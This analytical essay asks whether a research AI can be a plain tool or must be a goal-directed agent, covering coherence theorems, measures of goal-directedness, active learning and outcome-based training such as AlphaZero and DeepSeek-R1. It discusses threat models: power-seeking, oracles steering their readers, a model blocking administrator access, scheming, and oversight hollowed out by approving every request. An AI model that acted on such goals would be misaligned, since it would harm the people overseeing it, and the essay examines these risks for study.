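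*The Road to Wanting*, another of the book's online supplements, traces this kind of behaviour through simple machines and animals. A thermostat whose thermometer has stuck at 67°F runs the heater for ever, because nothing in it predicts what the heater should do. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to inspect it, and comes back for the cricket. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, up to forty times. A wasp from another colony of the same species stopped inspecting after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that beavers are more flexible still, and will fetch a different kind of twig if the ones they are using keep breaking. They attribute this flexibility to natural selection, which favoured each small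 increase because flexible strategies overcome more obstacles.

The supplement also compares two drivers. One memorises a list of turns, while the other learns the street map and can plan a route between any two points. The comparison illustrates well why working out a response beats storing one. But route-planning software also has a map and a search procedure, and it doesn't try to get anyone to a destination. The animals did acquire something like wants, but natural selection had favoured their ancestors for results in the world, namely survival and offspring. Their history is therefore better evidence about what that sort of selection produces than about whether planning ability could come without it.

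*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a crafty AI intent on destroying humanity could succeed. But it questions an earlier step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, where they reason about AI as though it had preferences.

### Goals inside a model

Karnofsky's 2011 program chooses actions by a score, *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), that depends on each action only through its predicted outcome, so the program's target fits Barnett and Gillen's definition of a consequentialist goal. Even if they are right that research requires such a goal, they haven't ruled out the tool that Karnofsky proposed. That tool searches through actions inside a model of the world and shows the result to a reader, whereas an agent chooses its own outputs for their effects on the world, including the reader.

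A chess engine can plan flexibly within a game without responding to anything outside it. MIRI's *The Problem* holds that solving problems over a long time is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior", and gives Stockfish, the leading chess engine, as an example. No opponent can persuade it to go easy, and if one plan fails it immediately finds another. But a reader of Soares's post pointed out that the engine does nothing if someone tips over the board, swaps the pieces or refuses to make its moves, because it has no representation of a game taking place in a room.

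A system may affect things outside its domain without having any goal about them. A commenter in another discussion described how a program like AlphaZero, which learns chess by playing against itself, might come to shut down other software. A very wide search early in the game could use up the computer's memory, and the operating system would then close some programs to free space. If the chess program survived, it would have more memory and would judge positions better, so training could reinforce the wide early search. The chess program would never represent the other software. The story is speculative, and a programmer could prevent this outcome by capping the program's memory.

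Proving a theorem or solving a chess position requires considering only what the problem specifies, but the quality of a fusion rocket design depends on what happens when people build it. In the discussion of the 2024 report, a reader argued that an AI is dangerous in the direct sense only if it chooses an output because of that output's effects on the future. If a problem can be solved without considering those effects, the reader expected training to find a solution that ignores them, since it is simpler. Gillen asked how such a system would rule out a rocket that fails because the metal is too weak.

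Gillen then noticed a possible exception, in which the system judges each design by what would happen if imaginary people built it in an imaginary world. That world would be realistic enough to test a rocket, but a goal about it might not lead to coherent action in the real world. The reader said this was roughly the idea, and warned against simulating political risks in detail, such as people who might block construction. Gillen still doubted that this would be any simpler for training to find, and thought the ability to handle new obstacles mattered more than simplicity.

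Karnofsky's tool relies on the same loophole, which gives more protection in some subjects than in others. A model of a rocket engine can leave out the people who will read the design, because metal behaves the same whatever they think. A plan to cure a disease depends on clinical trials, regulators and whether patients keep taking their pills. If the model leaves these people out, the plan will run into obstacles that a fuller model could have predicted. If it includes them, some of the highest-scoring plans may work by influencing people, possibly including the plan's reader. Karnofsky's program could print such a plan even though it would not choose it in order to influence the reader.

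A reader of Soares's post raised a related worry about oracles. An oracle that could design a fusion power plant would have to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans at least as well as an agent, because it could not watch events and adapt. It might think much as an agent does, with all the trial and error inside a simulation. It would have most of the machinery for pursuing a goal, and somebody could connect it to the means of acting that it lacked.

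### What the coherence theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to derive goals from rationality alone, without reference to tasks or training. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap this person's apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple, leaving them with an apple again and three cents less. Coherence theorems supposedly show that an agent is safe from such losses only if it acts as if it had a utility function *U* over outcomes and always picked the action *a* with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of P(*o* | *a*)*U*(*o*) over all outcomes *o*.

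*There are no coherence theorems* describes and attacks the rest of the argument, which is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow strategies that leave them worse off than some other available strategy. On this argument, people will therefore be able to describe the systems as maximising expected utility, and the systems will probably look goal-directed. The essay denies that any coherence theorems support the step from avoiding such strategies to maximising expected utility.

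The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a simpler objection. Take any system at all and write down what it would do after every possible history *h*. Then define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system maximises this utility function perfectly, because it earns 1 at every step and any other behaviour would earn less. The same is true of a robot that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the objection to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It calls the argument technically sound but maintains that coherence and goals are still connected.

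Barnett and Gillen's definition avoids this construction because a consequentialist goal depends only on the state that follows an action, while Shah's *U* depends on the actions themselves. Their claim is therefore not trivially true, but for the same reason no theorem that applies to every behaviour can establish it.

Yudkowsky answered Shah years later in a comment. He argued that someone could invent a preference for histories full of circular trades, but a system would not keep that preference through reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes, because trading in circles earns poor grades. He added that this is why the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face succeeded, and that agents with random preferences would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

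Another participant agreed that this could be a good argument but said it has two parts. The first must explain why results matter to the system, and the theorems apply only after that. For example, if teenagers playing a pretend stock market care only about making prices show their favourite silly numbers, they will pass up easy profits, and no theorem rules this out. Someone replied that such players soon run out of money, so the others end up setting the prices. Both points are right about markets. But a market removes the players who don't care about money, and an AI system faces similar pressure only if its training or its owners apply it.

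*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a weaker position than the one Shah attacked. It argues that coherence arguments identify a force pushing advanced systems to consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely, but do not prove that the systems will do so. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, and denies only that the coherence theorems show this.

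### Measuring goal-directedness

If every behaviour maximises something, a test for goals has to specify the goal first. MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that does this, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains and criticises. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that people can predict its choices by assuming that it optimises that function. Consider a mouse in a maze of two-way junctions, with cheese at one end. The measure is how much better people can predict the mouse's turns by assuming that it is heading for the cheese, with occasional mistakes, than by tossing a coin. The gain is 1 bit per turn if the mouse always turns towards the cheese, about 0.53 bits if it does so nine times in ten, and 0 if it turns at random.

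Rajcic and Søgaard found several cases where this measure works poorly. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every path is optimal, so a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves just like one that wanders at random. The measure also can't easily distinguish between goals that differ slightly in breadth, such as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or ending hunger. When two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, only an indication of how well a formal model fits a system.

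Their conclusion is less damaging to AI safety than it sounds, because developers don't need a complete list of every goal a system might have. They worry about a few particular goals, such as the one in Rajcic and Søgaard's own example, where a language model tries to stop people from gaining administrator access to it. People can name these goals, so a measure that depends on someone naming the goal can still be useful.

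Behaviour alone remains weak evidence about a system's goals, though. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goal may act helpfully because helpfulness serves that goal. It also finds that the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems is limited and often anecdotal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes intervening on a system to see whether some mechanism inside it stores and stabilises information about a goal. Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), is based partly on how American courts define intent. It gives the lowest score for purpose to a system that only reacts and represents no goal. It also checks whether a goal stays the same when instructions are ambiguous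 or when somebody deliberately tries to redirect the system.

### One lasting goal or whichever goal the context supplies

A tool AI should do badly on a test of whether its goals resist redirection, because it should drop one aim and take up another whenever its user does. When Gillen explained the change of mind about language models, a reader distinguished a system with a fixed goal that it works towards in every context from one that can work towards many goals, with the context deciding which it pursues, if any. The reader thought that great ability requires the flexibility to pursue goals but not a fixed goal, and that a fixed goal is far more obviously dangerous. A consultant, for example, has this flexibility and can plan a factory one day and its closure the next.

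Gillen replied that context-dependent goals are unstable. A person who stops what they are doing whenever they see ice cream will be worse at other things, notice this and try to change. Someone who doesn't care about free money on Tuesdays will regret on Wednesday that they passed it up. Gillen argued that competent research requires some long-term goals, which give a system reason to merge or remove such goals. Gillen conceded that the strength of this pressure varies, and was unsure how hard the inconsistencies are to remove.

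Both examples involve someone who remembers previous days and has a lasting interest in money. A language model that starts every task from the same internal numbers, with the goal written in its instructions, may have neither. A developer could give it a memory that carries over between tasks, or training could instill a lasting interest. The pressure Gillen describes depends on such lasting memory or interests, so it is a more serious concern for a system that keeps learning throughout a ten-year project than for one that answers each question afresh. It is more serious still if the system chooses what to learn next.

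Bengio and colleagues point out that any choice of what to value is arbitrary, so a goal-directed system needs a persistent state that keeps track of the choice. People can read and replace that state if it is a paragraph in the user's instructions, but they may not even know it exists if it is stored among the billions of numbers inside the model.

Paul Christiano, one of the originators of training from human feedback, objected to Soares's argument on similar grounds. If "wanting" X only means that a system, when asked how to get X, proposes good strategies that adapt to obstacles, then anyone can change what it wants by asking for something else. Arguments about the dangers of AI depend on people being unable to do that, so in Christiano's view they use "want" in two different senses. This is close to the engineer K. Eric Drexler's view that useful AI systems need not want anything.

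Someone else in the same discussion said that a person can work out a plan to destroy the world without wanting to carry it out. A defender of Soares agreed, but replied that a person who works out such a plan to answer a question still has other goals that the answer serves. The defender added that an AI good enough at hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. This is true of people, who already have other goals when they take up a question. Whether it is also true of an AI depends on how developers train it, and the difficulty of the questions doesn't settle that.

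MIRI says that long tasks require both skill at anticipating and adapting to obstacles and a disposition to keep going. The AI must have the skill itself to be useful, but the disposition can come from outside the model, from scientists who keep prompting it or from a scaffold.

A lasting goal alone would not determine how a system behaves either. MIRI argues that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, people who get in the way are obstacles just as a wall is, and more power would help it get past them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that power may well raise the chance of achieving a goal, but it doesn't follow that an agent will seek power, because agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the others for one.

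The argument shows that a system which plans research in the physical world must contain a search for steps that lead to a result. This counts against the hope that a model could do such research without containing anything like a goal. But a user can supply the search's target, and the system can discard it when the answer is finished, as Karnofsky's program does. To show that the system will also keep a target of its own, Barnett, Gillen, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise about memory, training or the people who run it.

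## Can a system learn enough without choosing its own experiments?

Karnofsky's program draws all its predictions from a fixed body of data, *D*. If *D* lacks the fact that would settle a question, someone or something has to find it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* builds much of its case against tool AI on this point. People often say that agents will win because they are more useful. Branwen adds that they will also be more intelligent, because an algorithm that learns to choose actions can also improve its own learning by choosing what to look at, how long to compute and which data to collect.

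### Where a system can make choices

Some choices occur within a single computation. A network that translates a sentence can give more weight to the words that matter most for the next word it writes, a method called attention. Some networks also compute for longer on harder inputs. During training, a program can pick which examples the network learns from and how far to adjust it after each one. Programs can also search for better network designs.

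A system can also influence which data it gets. An image classifier that learns from 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will probably answer "dog" every time, and would do better with 50 of each. In active learning, the system requests labels for the examples it would learn most from, often the ones it is least sure about.

Finally, a system can act in the outside world and learn from what happens. Branwen imagines training a robot arm to grip objects from a record of random movements. Gripping takes a long series of finely judged movements, so the record would probably contain no successful grip, and more random data would hardly help. An agent can try its best guess, see how it went and improve on it. (AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, likewise became superhuman only after it moved on from human games to playing against itself.)

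A tool can make most of these choices too. Attention is a formula that weights each part of the input, and a network that uses it "chooses" only in the sense that A* chooses which partial route to extend. A developer can let a program pick training examples or compare network designs before anyone asks the finished system a question. None of this requires the system to have any goal beyond answering accurately. Branwen's argument is much stronger for the outside world, where the data won't exist until someone acts to produce it.

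### The threshold example

Suppose a compound is harmless to cells below some dose between 0 and 1 milligram and kills them above it. A laboratory wants to find this threshold to within an error *e*. If it tests random doses, it learns only that the threshold lies between the highest harmless dose and the lowest deadly dose it tested. After *n* tests, that gap is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to 1/*e*, or about 1,000 tests for *e* = 0.001.

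If the laboratory can choose each dose after seeing the last result, it can start at 0.5 milligrams, then try 0.25 if the cells die or 0.75 if they live. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold, so the laboratory needs about log₂(1/*e*) tests. Ten are enough for *e* = 0.001, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For *e* = 0.000001, the laboratory would need 20 chosen tests or around a million random ones.

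Choosing the tests reduces how many are needed but doesn't necessarily save time. The ten chosen tests have to run one after another, whereas a large enough laboratory could run the thousand random ones at the same time. If each test takes a week, the chosen tests take ten weeks and the random ones take one.

### When the exponential saving disappears

Halving doesn't work well on every problem. Suppose instead that the compound works only within a window of doses 0.001 milligrams wide, which could lie anywhere in the range. A failed test now rules out only a thousandth of the range, and the laboratory should expect to run about 500 tests before it hits the window. Dasgupta proved in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that no way of choosing the tests avoids this. A wide window is much easier, because a few random tests are enough to hit it, and halving then finds both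 edges.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) studies programs that can ask an outside source for a counterexample to their current theory, as well as for the result of a particular test. For problems like the hidden window, asking for counterexamples can be exponentially more powerful than asking only for test results.

How fast a system learns also depends on whether it can request any experiment it likes. For example, a straight line on a chart of two drugs' doses might separate the safe combinations from the harmful ones. Wang and Dughmi (2026) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that a learner restricted to a fixed pool of combinations may need about 1/*e* tests. If the combinations in the pool lie along a curve, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, which recreates the hidden window. A learner that can request any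 combination needs only about log(1/*e*) tests. A tool AI that can propose new experiments may therefore learn far faster than one that can only pick items from an archive, even though neither carries out the experiments itself.

Errors in the measurements cause more trouble. If each test has a 10% chance of giving the wrong result, ten halvings all go the right way only 35% of the time. Repeating each test five times and taking the majority result raises this to about 92% and takes 50 tests, still far fewer than 1,000. But this works only if the results remain reliable near the threshold. If they get closer to a coin toss there, far more repeats are needed. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) notes that theorists have usually found exponential reductions in the data needed only for fairly simple types of rule and favourable noise, and that choosing the data brings no improvement when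 noise is high. Zhu restored the exponential reduction by letting the learned rule answer "don't know", with a penalty slightly below that of a random guess. A tool AI could do the same.

The last condition is that one of the candidate rules must be exactly right. *Active Learning* (2020) reports that the exponential gain typically disappears when none is. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that choosing experiments still helps for every class of rules, but by a factor tied to the error rate of the best rule available. If that rule is wrong 5% of the time, the saving is very roughly twentyfold, and it stays about the same however precise an answer the laboratory wants. In research, the true explanation is often missing from everyone's list, so a limited saving like this is more realistic than an exponential one.

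### The proof that agents can match tools

Branwen also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can decline to do anything except answer, in which case it behaves as a tool. Where actions don't help, it does as well as the tool, and where they do help, it can do better. In symbols, if *T* is the set of all possible tools and *A* is the set of all possible agents, with *T* contained in *A*, then

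max over *A* of performance ≥ max over *T* of performance.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible member of each set, and training may not find either one. Branwen partly addresses this problem by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. A larger set is usually harder to search. Zhu explains that in learning from random examples, the number of examples needed grows with a measure of how rich the set of candidate rules is. Branwen concedes that an agent may use up data learning to handle its extra flexibility. A developer could therefore end up with a tool that performs better than an agent trained with the same data and computing power.

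"Performance" also leaves out what people fear about agents. An agent that could decline to act may act anyway, and the proof doesn't count that for or against it. Branwen acknowledges that the "≥" allows a tie.

The proof also compares the agent with a tool working alone. But a tool whose users run a laboratory has access to the same experiments as an agent that runs the laboratory itself. Whether the tool learns less depends on whether it can identify useful experiments and tell people about them.

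### Self-directed learning

Barnett and Gillen doubt that people can choose a system's experiments for it without losing most of the benefit. They argue that new science requires facts and skills that no system could have had at the start. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley discovered how nerve cells produce electrical signals after placing electrodes inside an axon, the long fibre that carries the signal. Most axons are too thin for this, and the experiment was possible only because somebody had noticed that certain squids have enormous ones. During the Manhattan Project, scientists invented Monte Carlo methods, which estimate quantities that are hard to calculate by averaging over many random samples. A system trained before then would have had to invent the methods or learn them later.

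If people decide what the system learns next, they have to understand both the problem and what the system is missing. The research then can't go much faster than people can understand it, even when they are exploring approaches that turn out to fail. People may also not see why a piece of knowledge matters until afterwards, just as students often can't see the use of mathematics. Alternatively, the system can tell people what it needs to learn, and they can go along with it. Barnett and Gillen regard this as self-directed learning, with the system "using the human as a puppet", though they grant that the person might still stop it from learning something obviously harmful.

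The examples are good evidence that research has to build on discoveries made along the way, but weaker evidence about who must choose the next step. Hodgkin and Huxley used an existing observation about squids, and anyone can write down a method like Monte Carlo for others to apply. The puppet argument is convincing about oversight, since a person who approves every request checks nothing, but it doesn't show that the system has a goal. A driver who obeys every instruction from a route planner also adds nothing to the choice of route, and that doesn't give the planner a goal of its own. The danger of following a system's requests blindly depends on how the system arrives at them.

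### Calculating what an experiment would teach

Statisticians have had a way to calculate which experiment to run since 1956, when Dennis Lindley proposed expected information gain. It measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty, on average over its possible results. Uncertainty here means entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the *p* are the probabilities of the competing answers. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and a certain answer gives 0. If θ is the unknown fact and *y* is a possible result of experiment *x*, then

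EIG(*x*) = *H*(θ) − Σ P(*y* | *x*) *H*(θ | *y*, *x*).

Suppose a drug slows down an enzyme, and a scientist considers two explanations equally likely: the drug competes with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or it attaches elsewhere on the enzyme. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park et al., 2026) uses this case to show why the choice of experiment matters. If both explanations fit the first measurements equally well, repeating those measurements would yield about 0 bits of information. Adding a large amount of the molecule should help the enzyme recover if the drug is competing with it. If the enzyme recovers with probability 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second, either result will leave the scientist 90% sure of one explanation. This reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, an expected gain of 0.53 bits.

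The halving rule for the threshold follows from the same formula. If every dose is equally likely to be the threshold, a test in the middle of the range yields 1 bit, while a test a tenth of the way along yields 0.47 bits. A test with two possible results can yield at most 1 bit, and narrowing the range a thousandfold takes just under 10 bits, so no method can guarantee success in fewer than ten tests.

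*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) notes that scientists can score candidate experiments in this way before they collect any data. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) states the aim as choosing the design *x\** = argmax EIG(*x*), which has the same form as Karnofsky's program. The calculated value of an experiment doesn't depend on whether anyone runs it. A tool can print the ten best experiments with their scores for people to choose from, or a few lines of fixed code can send the top one to a robot. The system that calculates the scores doesn't need to want to see the result in either case.

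For safety, it matters that the standard formula treats θ as a fact that the experiment reveals but doesn't change. If θ were a future event, such as whether a company will still exist next year, bankrupting the company would count as a very informative experiment. Branwen mentions a similar worry that oracles might simplify the world to make questions easier to answer. A designer can rule this out by restricting θ to facts that the experiment cannot affect.

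### Savings in simulations and laboratories

In Yuh and colleagues' system, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, proposes equations that might explain the data. An ordinary numerical program fits each equation, calculates how well the data support it and picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain. After each result, the program sends the language model the updated probabilities and the places where the equations fit badly, and the model proposes new equations.

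A system that chose experiments by expected information gain was tested on four sets of simulated problems, including enzyme reactions and invented laws of physics. On all four, it ended with smaller prediction errors than a language model that chose experiments and predicted results directly. Two of the sets also included a comparison with random experiments. Choosing by expected information gain led to the lowest final error in both, although the other methods nearly caught up by the end on the problems about forces and motion.

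A separate comparison used 20 random observations per problem and 12 candidate equations, one of them correct. When the numerical program fitted the equations and chose among them, the error was lower by a factor of 4.7 than with the language model's direct predictions. The program picked the correct equation 84.8% of the time, against 79.3% for the language model, though the language model did better on two of the four sets. For this kind of work, a plain calculation can replace much of the judgement people might expect an agent to supply.

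Automated laboratories provide evidence from physical experiments. In a self-driving lab, a program chooses each experiment and machines carry it out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies with 63 comparisons between such a program and another strategy, usually random choice. The median program needed a sixth as many experiments to reach the same result, and the savings ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. Some of their cases were:

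| What the program optimised | Settings to adjust | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature for making a material (simulated) | 1 | Human experts, 13–14 trials | 10 trials |
| Toughness of a printed structure (physical tests) | 4 | Grid of 600 designs, three tests each | 18 times fewer experiments |
| Palladium films (simulated from measurements) | 4 | 10,000 random trials | 100 trials |
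| Light from quantum dots (physical tests) | 9 | 150 trials spread evenly | Better result after 4 more trials |
| Yield of a chemical reaction (recorded data) | 10 | 50 expert chemists | Ahead on average by trial 15 |

In the reaction study, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the program's over the first five experiments, presumably because the program had no knowledge of chemistry. But the program found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists did. The quantum dot study is less impressive than the 37.5-fold saving reported in the review. That figure is 150 trials divided by 4, but the program had learned from those 150 trials before it chose its four.

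The median probably also overstates the saving somewhat, because only about 40% of the self-driving lab papers that Adesiji and colleagues found made any such comparison, and laboratories with poor results had less reason to make one. Even so, a sixfold saving is large when each experiment is expensive. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* reports a similar saving in simulated biology, where its program recovered deleted information about what genes do at 10% of the cost of choosing experiments at random.

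A self-driving lab as a whole is a narrow agent, since it chooses and carries out a series of experiments towards a result. However, the calculation that chooses the experiments is what reduces the number needed, and people could get the same reduction by running the suggested experiments themselves. This would take longer, but the system would learn just as much from each result.

### Who decides which question to study

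All these programs start with a question that people have chosen. In the self-driving labs in the review, the user names the property to optimise and must also say what would count as success. *Active learning-guided mechanistic modeling reveals context-specific regulators of CXCL9 expression* compared several ways of choosing experiments on pancreatic cancer cells. CXCL9 is a protein that attracts immune cells. Rules that favoured promising conditions found more conditions in which the cells produced a lot of it. A rule that favoured uncertain conditions found fewer, but produced a model that predicted the cells' behaviour better overall. Which rule is better depends on whether the goal is a treatment or an explanation, and someone has to choose that goal.

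The calculation also depends on a list of possible explanations. Yuh and colleagues note that more data cannot by itself add an explanation missing from the list. In one of their runs, the correct equation was missing until the ninth observation, when the language model proposed it. The model needed no goals of its own to do this, but the possible answers were all equations in a few named variables. A program studying nerve signals could not give a high score to an experiment on squid if nobody had listed squid as something to test, and no list of experiments would include Monte Carlo methods.

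Expected information gain cannot determine which question to ask either, because it treats all bits alike. One bit about the cause of a disease counts the same as one bit about whether a coin in a drawer lies heads up. It also does not account for harm, so an experiment that releases a dangerous virus could score very well. People can fix both problems by scoring experiments on their expected value for a stated aim, with penalties for harm, instead of on information alone. If the aim were to cure a disease, the tool could then suggest new questions as well as experiments, and estimate how much answering each question would help.

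In a ten-year project, the question may change hundreds of times as trials and theories fail. People would not have to think of each new question themselves, but they would have to judge whether the tool's estimates still served the aim they had given it. Barnett and Gillen's objection applies most strongly here, because people in the laboratory may no longer understand the subject well enough to tell.

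## Can superhuman ability be trained without rewarding outcomes?

Even if a tool AI leaves every experiment to people, developers still have to train its abilities. Prediction training looks safest, because it never rewards a model for bringing anything about. But most of the available data records what people did, so a model that predicts it perfectly may be no better than they were. Training that rewards outcomes doesn't have this limit. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* even claims that "every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem". If so, developers can reach superhuman research ability only through training that strengthens any tendency to steer towards a result.

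### Go with and without human games

Board games offer the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how Google DeepMind used both to train AlphaGo. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, and it got 57% right. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, making the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had learned only from people. Neither network looked ahead, so the difference came entirely from training.

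The finished AlphaGo did look ahead, and its search worked best when the candidate moves came from the human-trained network. This was presumably because people consider a range of promising moves, while the copy trained by self-play had learned to settle on one. But a network trained on the copy's games was better at judging who was ahead. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the time, by four games to one.

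Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares it with a network of the same design trained on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, starting with only the rules. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and in a later match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6.

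AlphaZero's training is less foreign to prediction than these results suggest. For each position in a finished game, the network gives an estimate *v* of the final result and a probability *p* for each move. The search gives its own, better-considered probabilities π, and the game ends with a result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large, training minimises

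(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. Both parts are penalties for bad predictions, and the second closely resembles the penalty that language models learn from. The training is outcome-based because of where the data comes from. AlphaZero plays the moves that its search expects to win and then learns from the games that result, so its own choices keep changing what it learns from. In prediction training the data stays fixed.

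### A chess player that only predicts

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues on another DeepMind team, shows how much a model can learn from fixed data when the data is good enough. The team trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on positions from 10 million online games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and estimated the chance that it would lead to a win, and the transformer learned to predict those estimates rather than the moves people had played. To choose a move, it scores each legal move once, without looking further ahead, and plays the one with the highest score.

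The transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Its training never rewarded winning, so prediction alone can give a network very strong judgement about which actions lead to success.

The transformer depended on about 15 billion labels from Stockfish, which would take a single processor about 24 years to produce at 50 milliseconds each. Stockfish's developers had also trained its evaluation network partly on data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did. The transformer therefore learned from the results of both search and outcome-based training, and it was still weaker than Stockfish.

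The nature of the teacher is not a concern in chess, but in open research, a teacher good enough to label the best next step in a search for a cure would itself be a superhuman researcher. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists among the problems with tool AIs that developing one may first require another AI that is itself dangerous. A laboratory could keep such a teacher sealed off and release only the predictor that learned from it, but it would have to build the teacher first.

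### How a language model learns from right answers

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text. Since late 2024, developers have added a long stage of outcome-based training on problems that a checker can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers and programs that must pass tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the first detailed public account of this at large scale. Its method works as follows:

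1. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate attempts, each with its working and a final answer.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward *r*, essentially 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (There is also some reward for laying out the answer properly.)
3. The training program compares the attempts with one another. Each gets an advantage, (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where both figures come from the 16 rewards.
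4. The program adjusts the model to make every word of the attempts with a positive advantage more likely and every word of the others less likely, within limits on how far the model may move at once.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This gives a rare success a strong effect. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing from that question.

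This training grades the final answer, not the reasoning steps. A line of reasoning becomes more likely only because attempts containing it tended to reach the right answer, much as a move in Go becomes more likely because games containing it ended in a win.

DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started with a model trained only on prediction and did not first train it on step-by-step solutions written by people. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%, far above the average for human competitors. The answers also grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although nobody had rewarded either habit directly.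 The working was sometimes hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the reward did not penalize either problem.

### What the untrained model could already do

A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% looks like new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned that by allowing the models more attempts. They used a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,

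pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict, solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Outcome-based training raises the first to 90%, but the model gives up the unusual approach that occasionally solved the second, which falls to zero. The average scores would be:

| Attempts allowed (*k*) | Base model | After outcome-based training |
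|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The outcome-trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

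Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the outcome-trained model's solutions. They concluded that current training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create new kinds of reasoning. AlphaGo's self-play copy had narrowed its choices in the same way.

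Even if a model already has an ability after prediction training, it may succeed at long tasks too rarely for a tool's developers to rely on generating many attempts and checking them. Suppose a proof takes 50 decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 99%, the model succeeds in about 60% of attempts. For a proof with 500 decisions, the trained model would need around 150 attempts, and the base model would need more than 10^48. Long projects therefore depend mostly on making good steps more frequent. In work that is hard to check, developers couldn't pick out the one good attempt even if the model produced it.

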